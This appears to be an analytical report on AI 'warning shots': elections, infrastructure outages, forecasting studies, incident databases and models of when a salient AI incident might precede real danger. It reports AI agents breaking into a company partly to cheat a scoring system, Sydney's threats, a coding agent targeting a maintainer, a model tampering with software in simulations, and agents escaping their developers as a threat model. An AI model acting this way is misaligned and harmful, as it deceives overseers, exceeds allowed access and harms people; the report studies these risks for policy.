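By the autumn of 2026, candidates from both parties were talking about slow harms in their campaigns, including job losses, children's use of chatbots, and higher electricity bills, which many people blamed on AI data centres. In one poll that RealClearPolling cited in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, while 21% named job loss. Electricity costs are easier to notice than most slow harms because people get a bill every month showing the amount.

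Analysts differ on how much this mattered. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described AI as newly prominent and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it noted that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while pro-safety groups had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

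An issue can be prominent without changing many votes if voters don't clearly trust one party more on it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. A voter worried about AI had no obvious way to vote on it, except where a data centre was on the ballot.

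The same poll found that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. Some voters evidently connect job loss with loss of control over AI, which researchers and campaigners tend to treat as separate subjects.

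However, people could call every goal important, and most also called growing the economy important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up. Like the other polls from that autumn, it also can't separate the effect of slow harms from that of sudden ones.

### A lasting coalition, or people who get used to it

The hopeful view is that slow harms are better than a single accident at building a movement. Attention to an accident fades within weeks, but bills keep arriving and graduates keep looking for work. People who care about these problems also belong to groups that already know how to lobby, such as unions, parents' organisations and residents' associations. When a more frightening incident occurs, these groups could join AI safety campaigners in demanding a response. Public distrust of the government's handling of AI would help them. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that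 government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), and these people were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The decline of American factory towns gives some support to this view, but it also shows how slow the political response can be. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated roughly two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses eventually changed national politics, but the government didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, years after most of the jobs had disappeared. If a coalition against AI took that long to form, it would be too late to help with a danger that might arrive within a few years.

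The pessimistic view is that people adapt to slow harms, and that those who don't will ask for rules that don't stop AI companies from training more capable models. A union can win a rule that a person must approve every insurance claim, and parents can win age checks, while that training continues. Once these groups have what they wanted, they have less reason to stay in a coalition with people worried about extinction. Politicians can then cite the new laws as proof that they have dealt with AI.

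Opposition to data centres is a partial exception because companies need them to train and run their most capable models. A town that refuses one over noise or electricity prices makes this slightly harder, even if its residents aren't worried about superintelligence. But the company can usually build somewhere else, and many of the objections would disappear if it agreed to pay for its own power.

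## When the first shock points to the wrong risk

People can learn the wrong lesson from an event in three ways. They can get the cause wrong, as the public does in the invented power cut when it blames foreign hackers before an engineer finds the agent's log. They can know the cause but misjudge the danger it reveals, for example by concluding that one company bought bad software, when any agent with a cost target might have done the same. Or they can understand the danger but choose a poor remedy, such as using a second AI system with the same weaknesses to monitor the first.

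Getting one of these wrong doesn't always mean getting the others wrong. Regulators introduced trading pauses after the 2010 flash crash before they knew what had caused it, and the pauses were still a good idea. A series of computer failures in November 2026 made all three mistakes possible.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email service failed and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every US airport. Customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost its classified internal network. Many people suspected an attack, which was reasonable after a summer of break-ins by AI agents and attacks on water plants. On 17 November, *Fortune* ran a headline describing bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

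Officials denied that there had been an attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain there hadn't been one and blamed new technology running on very old computers, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

The *Washington Sun*, citing three anonymous sources, then reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that rushed security fixes had caused the outages. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and agencies now use AI models to search their own systems for flaws. They know that attackers have similar tools, so they hurry to install the fixes, and installing too many at once can overwhelm a system. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

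A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, gave this some support by linking the NSA and bank outages to botched fixes (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). But some of the operators' own explanations, collected in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), fit this account better than others.

| System | What happened | The operator's explanation | Fit with rushed fixes |
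|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 12–13 November | At worst, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding | A defect in a fix from July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline | Partial, since the faulty fix was four months old |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | A nationwide halt and about 12,500 cancelled flights, not all because of the halt | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them where a contractor had been installing a router | Weak |
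| Banks, the following week | Delays in online banking | A software bug at JPMorgan Chase | Possible |
| NSA, the following week | The classified network went offline | Routine maintenance | Possible |

A Microsoft executive also said that AI tools hadn't caused the email failure. So AI probably contributed to some of the outages by finding flaws that people then fixed in a hurry, but the evidence is thin and doesn't cover all of them. No federal agency has published an account of the failures as a group.

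Headlines were less precise. According to Tangermann's, banks and the NSA had admitted that AI caused the outages, though the article itself explained that it had done so indirectly. Someone who read only the headline could easily imagine a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Lessons people drew from the outages

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, found the explanation partly reassuring because it meant nobody had attacked, but he thought it showed how much essential infrastructure depends on old, vulnerable software. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) similarly treated the outages as a preview of what happens as AI keeps finding serious flaws in ageing systems. Warner said more broadly that AI was moving faster than people could manage its consequences.

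People in the software industry mostly saw a management problem but disagreed about how serious it was. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that a model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. He added that the person who approves the fix sees only the recommendation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered the disruption a necessary phase. He expected the number of newly found flaws to peak and then decline, and compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

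Shah's diagnosis points to better tools, Steinhauer's to patience, and Calvin's to replacing old systems. Warner's could equally support slower AI development or more money for security staff. None of them concluded that AI systems might escape human control, and they were right not to, because the outages gave no sign of it. The outages do weaken the argument that defenders mainly need more AI, because finding flaws was apparently the fast part of the banks' work.

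### A false alarm about a drone

People can also be frightened by an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when told to hold fire. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

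The story spread worldwide within days. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said that no such simulation had taken place and that Colonel Hamilton had been describing a thought experiment (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton said he had misspoken, but added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

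He had a point, since a thought experiment is an argument, and the correction didn't weaken it. But people had passed the story on because they thought it was a test result, and those who felt foolish afterwards may have become harder to warn. There is some evidence for this effect with tornadoes. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

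In 2026 METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company largely to learn how to cheat a scoring system. This was close to the plot of Hamilton's drone story, so readers who remembered that story had some reason to assume that this one was also made up.

### How far an event should change someone's mind

People can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an event should change their estimate of the probability of a danger. They start with their estimate from before the event, then compare how likely the event would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if the danger weren't.

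Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that companies will lose control of much more capable AI systems. Then something happens that had a 60% chance of happening if you are right to worry and a 20% chance if you aren't, so it is three times as likely if the danger is real. Your new estimate should be:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

If the event had a 60% chance of happening either way, the same calculation gives 10%, so you should not change your estimate. As with Slovic's signal value, you can learn more from a harmless event than from a deadly one.

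The rule also means that anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk after a warning shot should lower it, at least slightly, if none comes. In the first example, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 5% if the event doesn't happen.

Under this rule, the November outages should change some risk estimates more than others. Overworked engineers would install faulty fixes whether or not anyone is going to lose control of a superintelligent system, so the outages should barely change estimates of that risk. They should have more effect on estimates of how often bank and airport systems will fail over the next few years. Asking whether the outages were "a warning about AI" fails to distinguish between these two risks.

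However, people have to judge the 60% and the 20% for themselves before they can apply the rule, and two people who agree on every fact of an event can still disagree about how surprising it was.

### What would persuade the sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the forecasting study that Philip Tetlock helped to run, asked people for judgements of this kind in advance. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 at 0.1%. Participants then said what they would believe if various things happened by 2030.

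People who doubt the value of warning shots often quote two of the results to argue that a test report would persuade sceptics more than a disaster would. Sceptics would put the risk at 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but at only 0.25% after AI had done enormous damage.

The original figures don't support that. The popular comparison takes one number from questions asked in a quick format, with about ten minutes for each forecast, and the other from questions asked in a slower format, with about an hour.

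| If this happened by 2030 | Sceptics' median, ten-minute forecast | Sceptics' median, one-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| AI causes one disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.25% | Not asked |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.32% | 1.3% |

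The 0.25% figure is also for a single disaster, though people sometimes quote it for the escalating series. Within either format, two escalating disasters would move the sceptics slightly more than the evaluators' report would, but with only 11 people in the group, such small differences mean little. It is safer to conclude that all of these events would leave the typical sceptic at or near 1%.

Raising a forecast from 0.1% to only 0.25% isn't necessarily stubborn. It implies that the event is two and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, whereas a rise to 1% implies about ten times. The smaller ratio is defensible for a disaster defined partly by its cost, because a disaster can be expensive without an AI going rogue. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.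 Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a future in which AI was behind at least half of the costliest cyberattacks and a breach had killed or injured at least 100 people, but this scenario hardly changed either group's forecast.

Participants may also have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. For "AI evades shutdown", a sceptic may have imagined a technicality, and a worried participant a system resisting a government. The forecasts also took account of how people would respond. In the one-hour format, two growing disasters would have lowered the worried group's median from 25% to 17%, perhaps because some of them expected governments to act. In the quick format, the same disasters would have raised it to 37%.

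One question asked whether a developer would try to disable an expensive model of its own after the model did something like hack computers unprompted. This has arguably happened, since OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The sceptics had given such an event a 5% chance by 2030 and said it would put their risk estimate at 0.2%, while the worried group said it would put theirs at 30%. If both groups updated as they said they would, one of the most alarming AI incidents so far should have widened the gap between them from about 25 percentage points to about 30.

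The most informative question for the typical sceptic was whether other superforecasters would come to take the risk seriously. The worried group gave the same weight to well-known alignment researchers. This could be sensible, because people you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. It also resembles the behaviour of the students in the smoky room, who looked at each other before deciding whether to be afraid.

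### How people explained Sydney away

Microsoft's Sydney chatbot made threats and told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. The threats became a joke in 2023, and Microsoft mostly stopped this behavior by limiting conversation length.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern argues that people will keep explaining away deceptive behaviour by AI. People say they will worry when they see a system try to deceive someone and fail. But a weak system's failed attempt looks clumsy, even endearing, just as a small child's threat to kill you is funny. Adults laugh at the threat only because they are confident that the child will grow up to have a conscience, and Gwern thinks they have no grounds for similar confidence about AI.

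He adds that people can read any near-miss in two ways. Some are horrified to hear about the times nuclear war almost started, while others feel safer because it never did. Investigators of industrial accidents regularly find that staff had seen the fault many times and had stopped worrying because nothing bad had happened. OpenAI's staff did something similar in June 2026, when they let their tests continue after an alert.

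Sydney was at least some evidence that AI is hard to control, because a large company had released a product that behaved in ways it didn't want and hadn't foreseen. Microsoft's patch didn't cancel that evidence, since limiting the conversations didn't reveal why Sydney had behaved that way. Gwern reports that later models from other companies could slip into the same persona, probably because their training data included transcripts of the original.

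But his conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too strong. Officials and many people in the industry did take the Hugging Face break-in seriously, and OpenAI adopted the phrase. His argument works best against people who never said what would convince them. The sceptics in the forecasting study did say, and they gave numbers, so others can hold them to it. A government could do the same by announcing in advance which test results or incidents would lead it to halt a training run. It might still find an excuse not to act, but it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

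### Sputnik and the missile gap

Even when an event convinces people of a danger, their response may make it worse. Sputnik is the usual example of a successful warning shot, because it led the United States to spend far more on science. In 1958 Congress passed a large education bill, and the government created NASA and the research agency ARPA.

The launch showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead across the world. Many American politicians also wrongly inferred that the Soviets had, or would soon have, far more of these missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built even more of its own.

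A shock that people blame on a rival's progress will probably lead to a race, even if it could have taught them something else. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", by which he did not mean that anyone should slow down.

### When the cost of disaster cancels out

Developers may keep racing even if they understand the danger perfectly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares what a developer can expect from deploying AGI first with what it can expect from coming second:

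going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize and S is the loser's share of it. π is the chance that the AGI does what its makers intend, D is the damage from a catastrophe if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the investment. Both lines contain (1 − π)D, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is larger than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

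Suppose the investment costs 10, the chance of success is 50%, the loser gets nothing and a catastrophe would cost 100. Each developer then prefers to go first for any prize above 20, although the winner can expect to lose money unless the prize is above 120. If a warning shot convinces everyone that a catastrophe would cost 200, the prize must be above 220 for the winner to expect a profit, but each developer still prefers to go first for any prize above 20, so they race as before with a worse expected result.

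Overconfidence makes this worse. If each developer believes its own chance of success is 55% and its rival's is 50%, it will go first for any prize above about 9. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe lowers that threshold to zero, because each developer then believes that stopping its rival would benefit everyone.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are two developers, alike in every way that matters, who care only about average outcomes and not about risk.
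- The winner takes nearly everything.
- A catastrophe hurts both equally.
- The race has already begun, and if one developer holds back, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster.

This result depends mostly on the last assumption. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, the value of waiting would be zero and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. With the same numbers, a developer would then need a prize above 120 to justify deploying, or 220 after the warning. The paper draws this contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first preserves the peace. It also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice *before* a race starts, in which a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. A warning shot could therefore matter a great deal if it came with a believable way to check that rivals had stopped too.

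The paper states flatly that warning shots won't deter developers, but its own formula allows an exception. Developers could learn from a shock that success is less likely, rather than that failure would be worse. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, the prize needed to justify going first doubles from 20 to 40. In practice this may not help much, since AI companies expect a prize vastly larger than their investment.

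After the July break-in, OpenAI postponed training runs and delayed Astra, which showed more restraint than the model predicts. But it released Astra within a few months, so the delay is weak evidence that a shock can stop a race.

### COVID-19 and the next pandemic

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than any AI incident so far. The World Health Organization estimated that it had directly or indirectly caused almost 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Governments spent trillions of dollars on the emergency but did much less to prevent another pandemic.

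In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded most of it. Countries didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they postponed the difficult rules on sharing dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines. That same month, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began, a US executive order paused federal funding for the riskiest research that makes viruses more dangerous.

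The dispute over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory partly explains this, because each side could see the other's preferred reform as an admission of guilt. In principle, the dispute needn't have mattered. If you think there is a 30% chance that a laboratory leak killed millions of people, that is reason enough to make laboratories safer, and the 70% chance that the virus came from animals is reason enough to regulate the wildlife trade.

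Many people also turned against the pandemic response, and some evidently came to see lockdowns and vaccines as the danger. By September 2021 more than half of American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. In August 2025 the federal government cancelled almost $500 million of work on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind the most successful shots of the pandemic. After an AI disaster, emergency controls on computers or chatbots could become unpopular in the same way, and politicians might promise never to impose them again.

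Governments could fight COVID-19 without agreeing on how to prevent the next pandemic, and the fight took nearly all their attention. A smaller AI incident that ended quickly might leave officials more time to think about prevention, but it would also give them less reason to do so.

### Useful institutions from a mistaken shock

A shock that points to the wrong risk can still do good if it creates institutions that also help with other dangers. For example, the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl applies to many kinds of reactor accidents. ARPA turned out to be useful even though the missile gap wasn't real.

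The November outages have already prompted a bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on 17 November. According to Hanson, it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find out why serious incidents happened and recommend how to prevent more. In September Senator Ed Markey had proposed a similar board that could compel witnesses to testify.

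Such a board would be worth having even if AI had nothing to do with the outages. It could have investigated the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for OpenAI to choose its own investigators. It would also help with the first of the three errors, because someone other than the organisation that failed would explain the cause to the public.

The United States had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which in 2024 blamed Microsoft for avoidable mistakes that let Chinese hackers read officials' email. But the board had no power to demand evidence, and it never examined an accidental outage. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, during an investigation into Chinese hacking, and hasn't replaced them, which shows that an institution created in response to a shock can disappear after the shock fades.

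A board that Congress designs with faulty updates in mind will probably hire people who understand networks, and they might not know how to interpret a model that hides its reasoning. The board would investigate after an incident, so it couldn't stop a company from training a dangerous system. But its staff could learn, and Congress could extend its powers more easily than create a new agency during an emergency. Both proposals are still in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

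## The types compared, and which is likely to come first

No type of event does well on all four of visibility, attribution, resonance and timeliness. In the table, E marks a rating based mainly on events that involved AI, and A marks one based mainly on argument, including comparisons with older events that didn't involve AI. For timeliness, E means only that such events have already happened. Nobody knows how much time is left before the greater danger, so every timeliness rating is partly guesswork.

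| Type | Visibility | Attribution | Resonance | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfake | Medium (E): big news in the country that is voting, minor elsewhere | Medium (E): people accept that AI made the fake but blame whoever ordered it | Low (E): voters have seen hundreds of AI ads | High (E): convincing fakes arrived in 2023 |
| Market crash | High (A): prices are public within seconds | Low (A): investigators would need months | Medium (A): depends on how long the losses last | Medium (A): trading firms are cautious about giving agents control |
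| Cyberattack | Medium (E): one campaign made front pages, others didn't | Medium (E): only the logs show how much AI did | Low (E): the known AI attacks disrupted few lives | High (E): AI did most of the work in a campaign in 2025 |
| Rogue agent or lab accident | Medium (E): officials reacted, but many people never heard | High (E): the developer confessed | High (E): the story horrified people who heard it | Medium (E): agents still stopped when engineers ended the tests |
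| Biosecurity near-miss | Low (E): companies and police rarely talk | Medium (A): a trial could reveal the conversations, but many cases won't reach one | High (A): people dread disease | Medium (A): the news may come a year late |
| Military accident | Medium (E): a bombed school is news at once, a false report isn't | Low (E): people dispute AI's role for months | Medium (E): anger goes to armies and commanders | High (E): the first disputed case dates from 2020 |
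| Slow harm | Medium (E): one death or one statistic can make news | Medium (E): clear in saved chats, unclear in layoffs | Medium (E): strong for children, weaker for jobs | Medium (E): unease came early, but politics can take years |

Several of these ratings could reasonably be a step higher or lower. The market row has the weakest support because it rests entirely on argument. The slow-harm row averages two very different kinds of harm, since a teenager's death linked to a chatbot is much more like an acute event than a hiring freeze is.

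The ratings in the first three columns also combine more like a product than an average, so one low rating can cancel out high ones. A biosecurity near-miss could terrify everyone who heard about it and still have no effect because almost nobody did. Rogue agents and slow harms are the only types without a low rating.

The ratings describe a typical event, though, and people may remember an exception. An AI cyberattack that left a large region without fuel for a week would have high resonance, whatever the table's rating for other AI cyberattacks.

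### Combining frequency with salience

A type of event that people usually ignore can still provide the first warning shot if it happens often enough. Suppose that events of type i happen at random, at an average rate of λᵢ a year, and that a share sᵢ of them become salient. Salient events of that type then happen λᵢ × sᵢ times a year on average. The chance that the first salient event is of type i is its share of the total:

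P(first is type i) = λᵢsᵢ ÷ Σλⱼsⱼ

Σ means the sum over all types. The formula works because, in any short period, the chance of a salient event of one type is proportional to that type's rate, and the chance of a salient event of any type is proportional to the sum of the rates.

If the dangerous capability arrives at a rate of δ a year, the same reasoning gives the chance that a salient event comes before it:

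P(salient event comes before the danger) = Σλⱼsⱼ ÷ (Σλⱼsⱼ + δ)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Type | Events a year (λ) | Share that become salient (s) | Salient events a year (λ × s) | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Election deepfakes | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Biosecurity near-misses | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |

Together, these types produce 0.42 salient events a year, or about one every 2.4 years. If δ is 0.5, so that the danger takes two years to arrive on average, a salient event has about a 46% chance (0.42 ÷ 0.92) of coming first.

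The result depends heavily on the shares, which are the hardest numbers to estimate. If only 5% of rogue-agent events became salient, rogue agents and deepfakes would be equally likely to come first, and the chance of any warning before the danger would fall to 31%.

The rate and the share also depend on what counts as an event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* includes a case in which a software maintainer rejected an AI coding agent's code, and the agent researched the maintainer and then publicly targeted them. Counting every case like this would raise the rate for rogue agents and lower the share that become salient.

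A warning that comes a week before the danger wouldn't help much. If governments need a year to respond, the chance of a useful warning is the 46% multiplied by e^(−0.5 × 1), the probability that the danger takes at least another year to arrive. That gives about 28%.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases are a possible source for real rates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

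Part of the difference comes from how the OECD's monitor groups articles. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may record an incident again when newspapers return to the story a week later.

Both databases miss many incidents. For an incident to appear, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition. Small differences at each step compound. To use invented numbers, if an incident has a 90% chance of passing each of these six steps, it has a 53% chance of being included, but at 60% per step the chance is less than 5%.

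Mengesha and colleagues think incident databases are very likely to record a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States, but probably won't record a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also notes that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, says the databases probably under-count slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

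Self-driving cars provide a rare check on these counts, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month and none in more than half of the months, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

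In the arrival model, a count from a news-based database is therefore closer to λ × s than to λ, because journalists have already selected the events that interested them. Multiplying the count by s would adjust for public attention twice. Biosecurity near-misses mostly stay secret, so for them the count is of very little use in estimating either λ or λ × s.

Deepfake incidents are common enough to allow a rough estimate of how often one becomes a warning shot. Abraham and colleagues found 296 in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, or about 34 a year. If none of them was a warning shot, the true share is probably below 1%, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases). This fits the invented figure of 0.01, but 1% is an upper limit, and the 296 include fraud as well as election fakes.

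Trends are also hard to interpret. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD's monthly count of incidents and hazards rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. By then, people used AI far more and journalists wrote far more about it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reporters may stop covering incidents once AI becomes routine, which could lower the count.

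A single entry can also represent anything from one case to thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries covered about 10,000 to 110,000 cases, because some summarised many cases at once, for example by reporting figures OpenAI had released about its users.

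### When one advance brings both the warning and the danger

In the arrival model, warnings and the danger arrive independently and at constant rates. Cebrian and colleagues make a similar assumption about reports of AI risks, and consider it reasonable because the reports come from many different sources. The assumption is much harder to defend for rogue agents, because an agent that is better at breaking into other companies is probably also better at escaping its developer for good. One advance can therefore make both the warning and the danger more likely.

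Suppose first that faster progress triples every rate. The chance that a salient event comes before the danger stays at 46%, because the ratios between the rates don't change. But the average time between the warning and the danger falls from two years to eight months, and the chance of at least a year's notice falls from 28% to 10%.

Progress in hacking has sped up in roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises the growth in a year from about threefold to about sixfold. Two models released that spring beat both trends.

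*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A forecast made over the summer that assumed a constant rate of attacks would have been wrong by November.

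The NCSC thought the rise was largely due to freely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models. It had seen attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses. Because criminals mostly use what is cheap, the leading companies may already have much more dangerous systems by the time an attack frightens people.

The size of each advance matters as well as the average pace. Suppose Kokotajlo's narrow range, between systems too weak to do much damage and those too capable to fail, is two points wide on some scale of ability. If each new model is one point better than the last, at least one will almost certainly fall within the range. If each is five points better, the chance that any of them does is only two in five, and otherwise developers go straight from a model that can do little damage to a dangerous one.

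AISI's tests in 2026 include examples of both gradual and abrupt progress. One test in the spring was a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The results published on 1 December look more like a jump. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive,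 Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

Success rates can make steady progress look sudden. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time will finish only about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72%. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results don't show what ordinary users could do.

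*What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never beat Zero Energy, was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. It worked with a stronger, unreleased model, so its test result isn't an exact measure of what the July agents could do. Still, the result is further evidence that those agents fell within Kokotajlo's range, since at least one of them could attack a real company but couldn't beat a well-defended network.

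That range may have been narrow. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, although Astra hadn't been involved in the July attack. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating. If this ability is the danger that matters, the July attack gave people about four months' notice, whereas if the danger is an agent that nobody can switch off, it hasn't arrived yet.

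More capable models may also cause more incidents. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What forecasters expected

The best-known market on warning shots is *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, which the AI researcher Leo Gao created on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The price was 16% in April 2025 and 18% that December, when much less time was left. A 16% chance over 18 months implies about 0.12 warning shots a year, while 18% over ten months implies about 0.24. The implied rate roughly doubled, but with fewer than 70 traders and no real money, the change could easily be noise.

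The evidence fits "no" better than "yes", however Gao ruled when the deadline passed. OpenAI probably met the conditions, since it called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, postponed training runs and delayed a model. But a "yes" also required a second of the six listed organisations to change direction. Google and Meta are on the list, but neither is known to have changed its priorities in a similar way. Anthropic isn't on the list, so its agreement to let METR investigate wouldn't have counted.

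The question also excluded changes of attitude caused by a series of smaller events. An incident that horrified focus groups and led members of Congress to demand testimony can therefore fail to qualify, so the market is a poor guide to how the public will react.

Markets on individual types of event are even thinner. Manifold's traders rightly doubted that a fake White House official would set off a military incident, and *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* resolved "no" in October 2025. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* stood at 11%, but only five people had traded on it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm before 2027 that the July agents had also taken OpenAI's model weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm*).

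Market creators also have to deal with attribution. *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counted only incidents that could be blamed directly on an AI system or its misuse. One trader objected that nothing would ever qualify. An incident could convince the public that AI was to blame but fail such a test, or pass the test without convincing the public.

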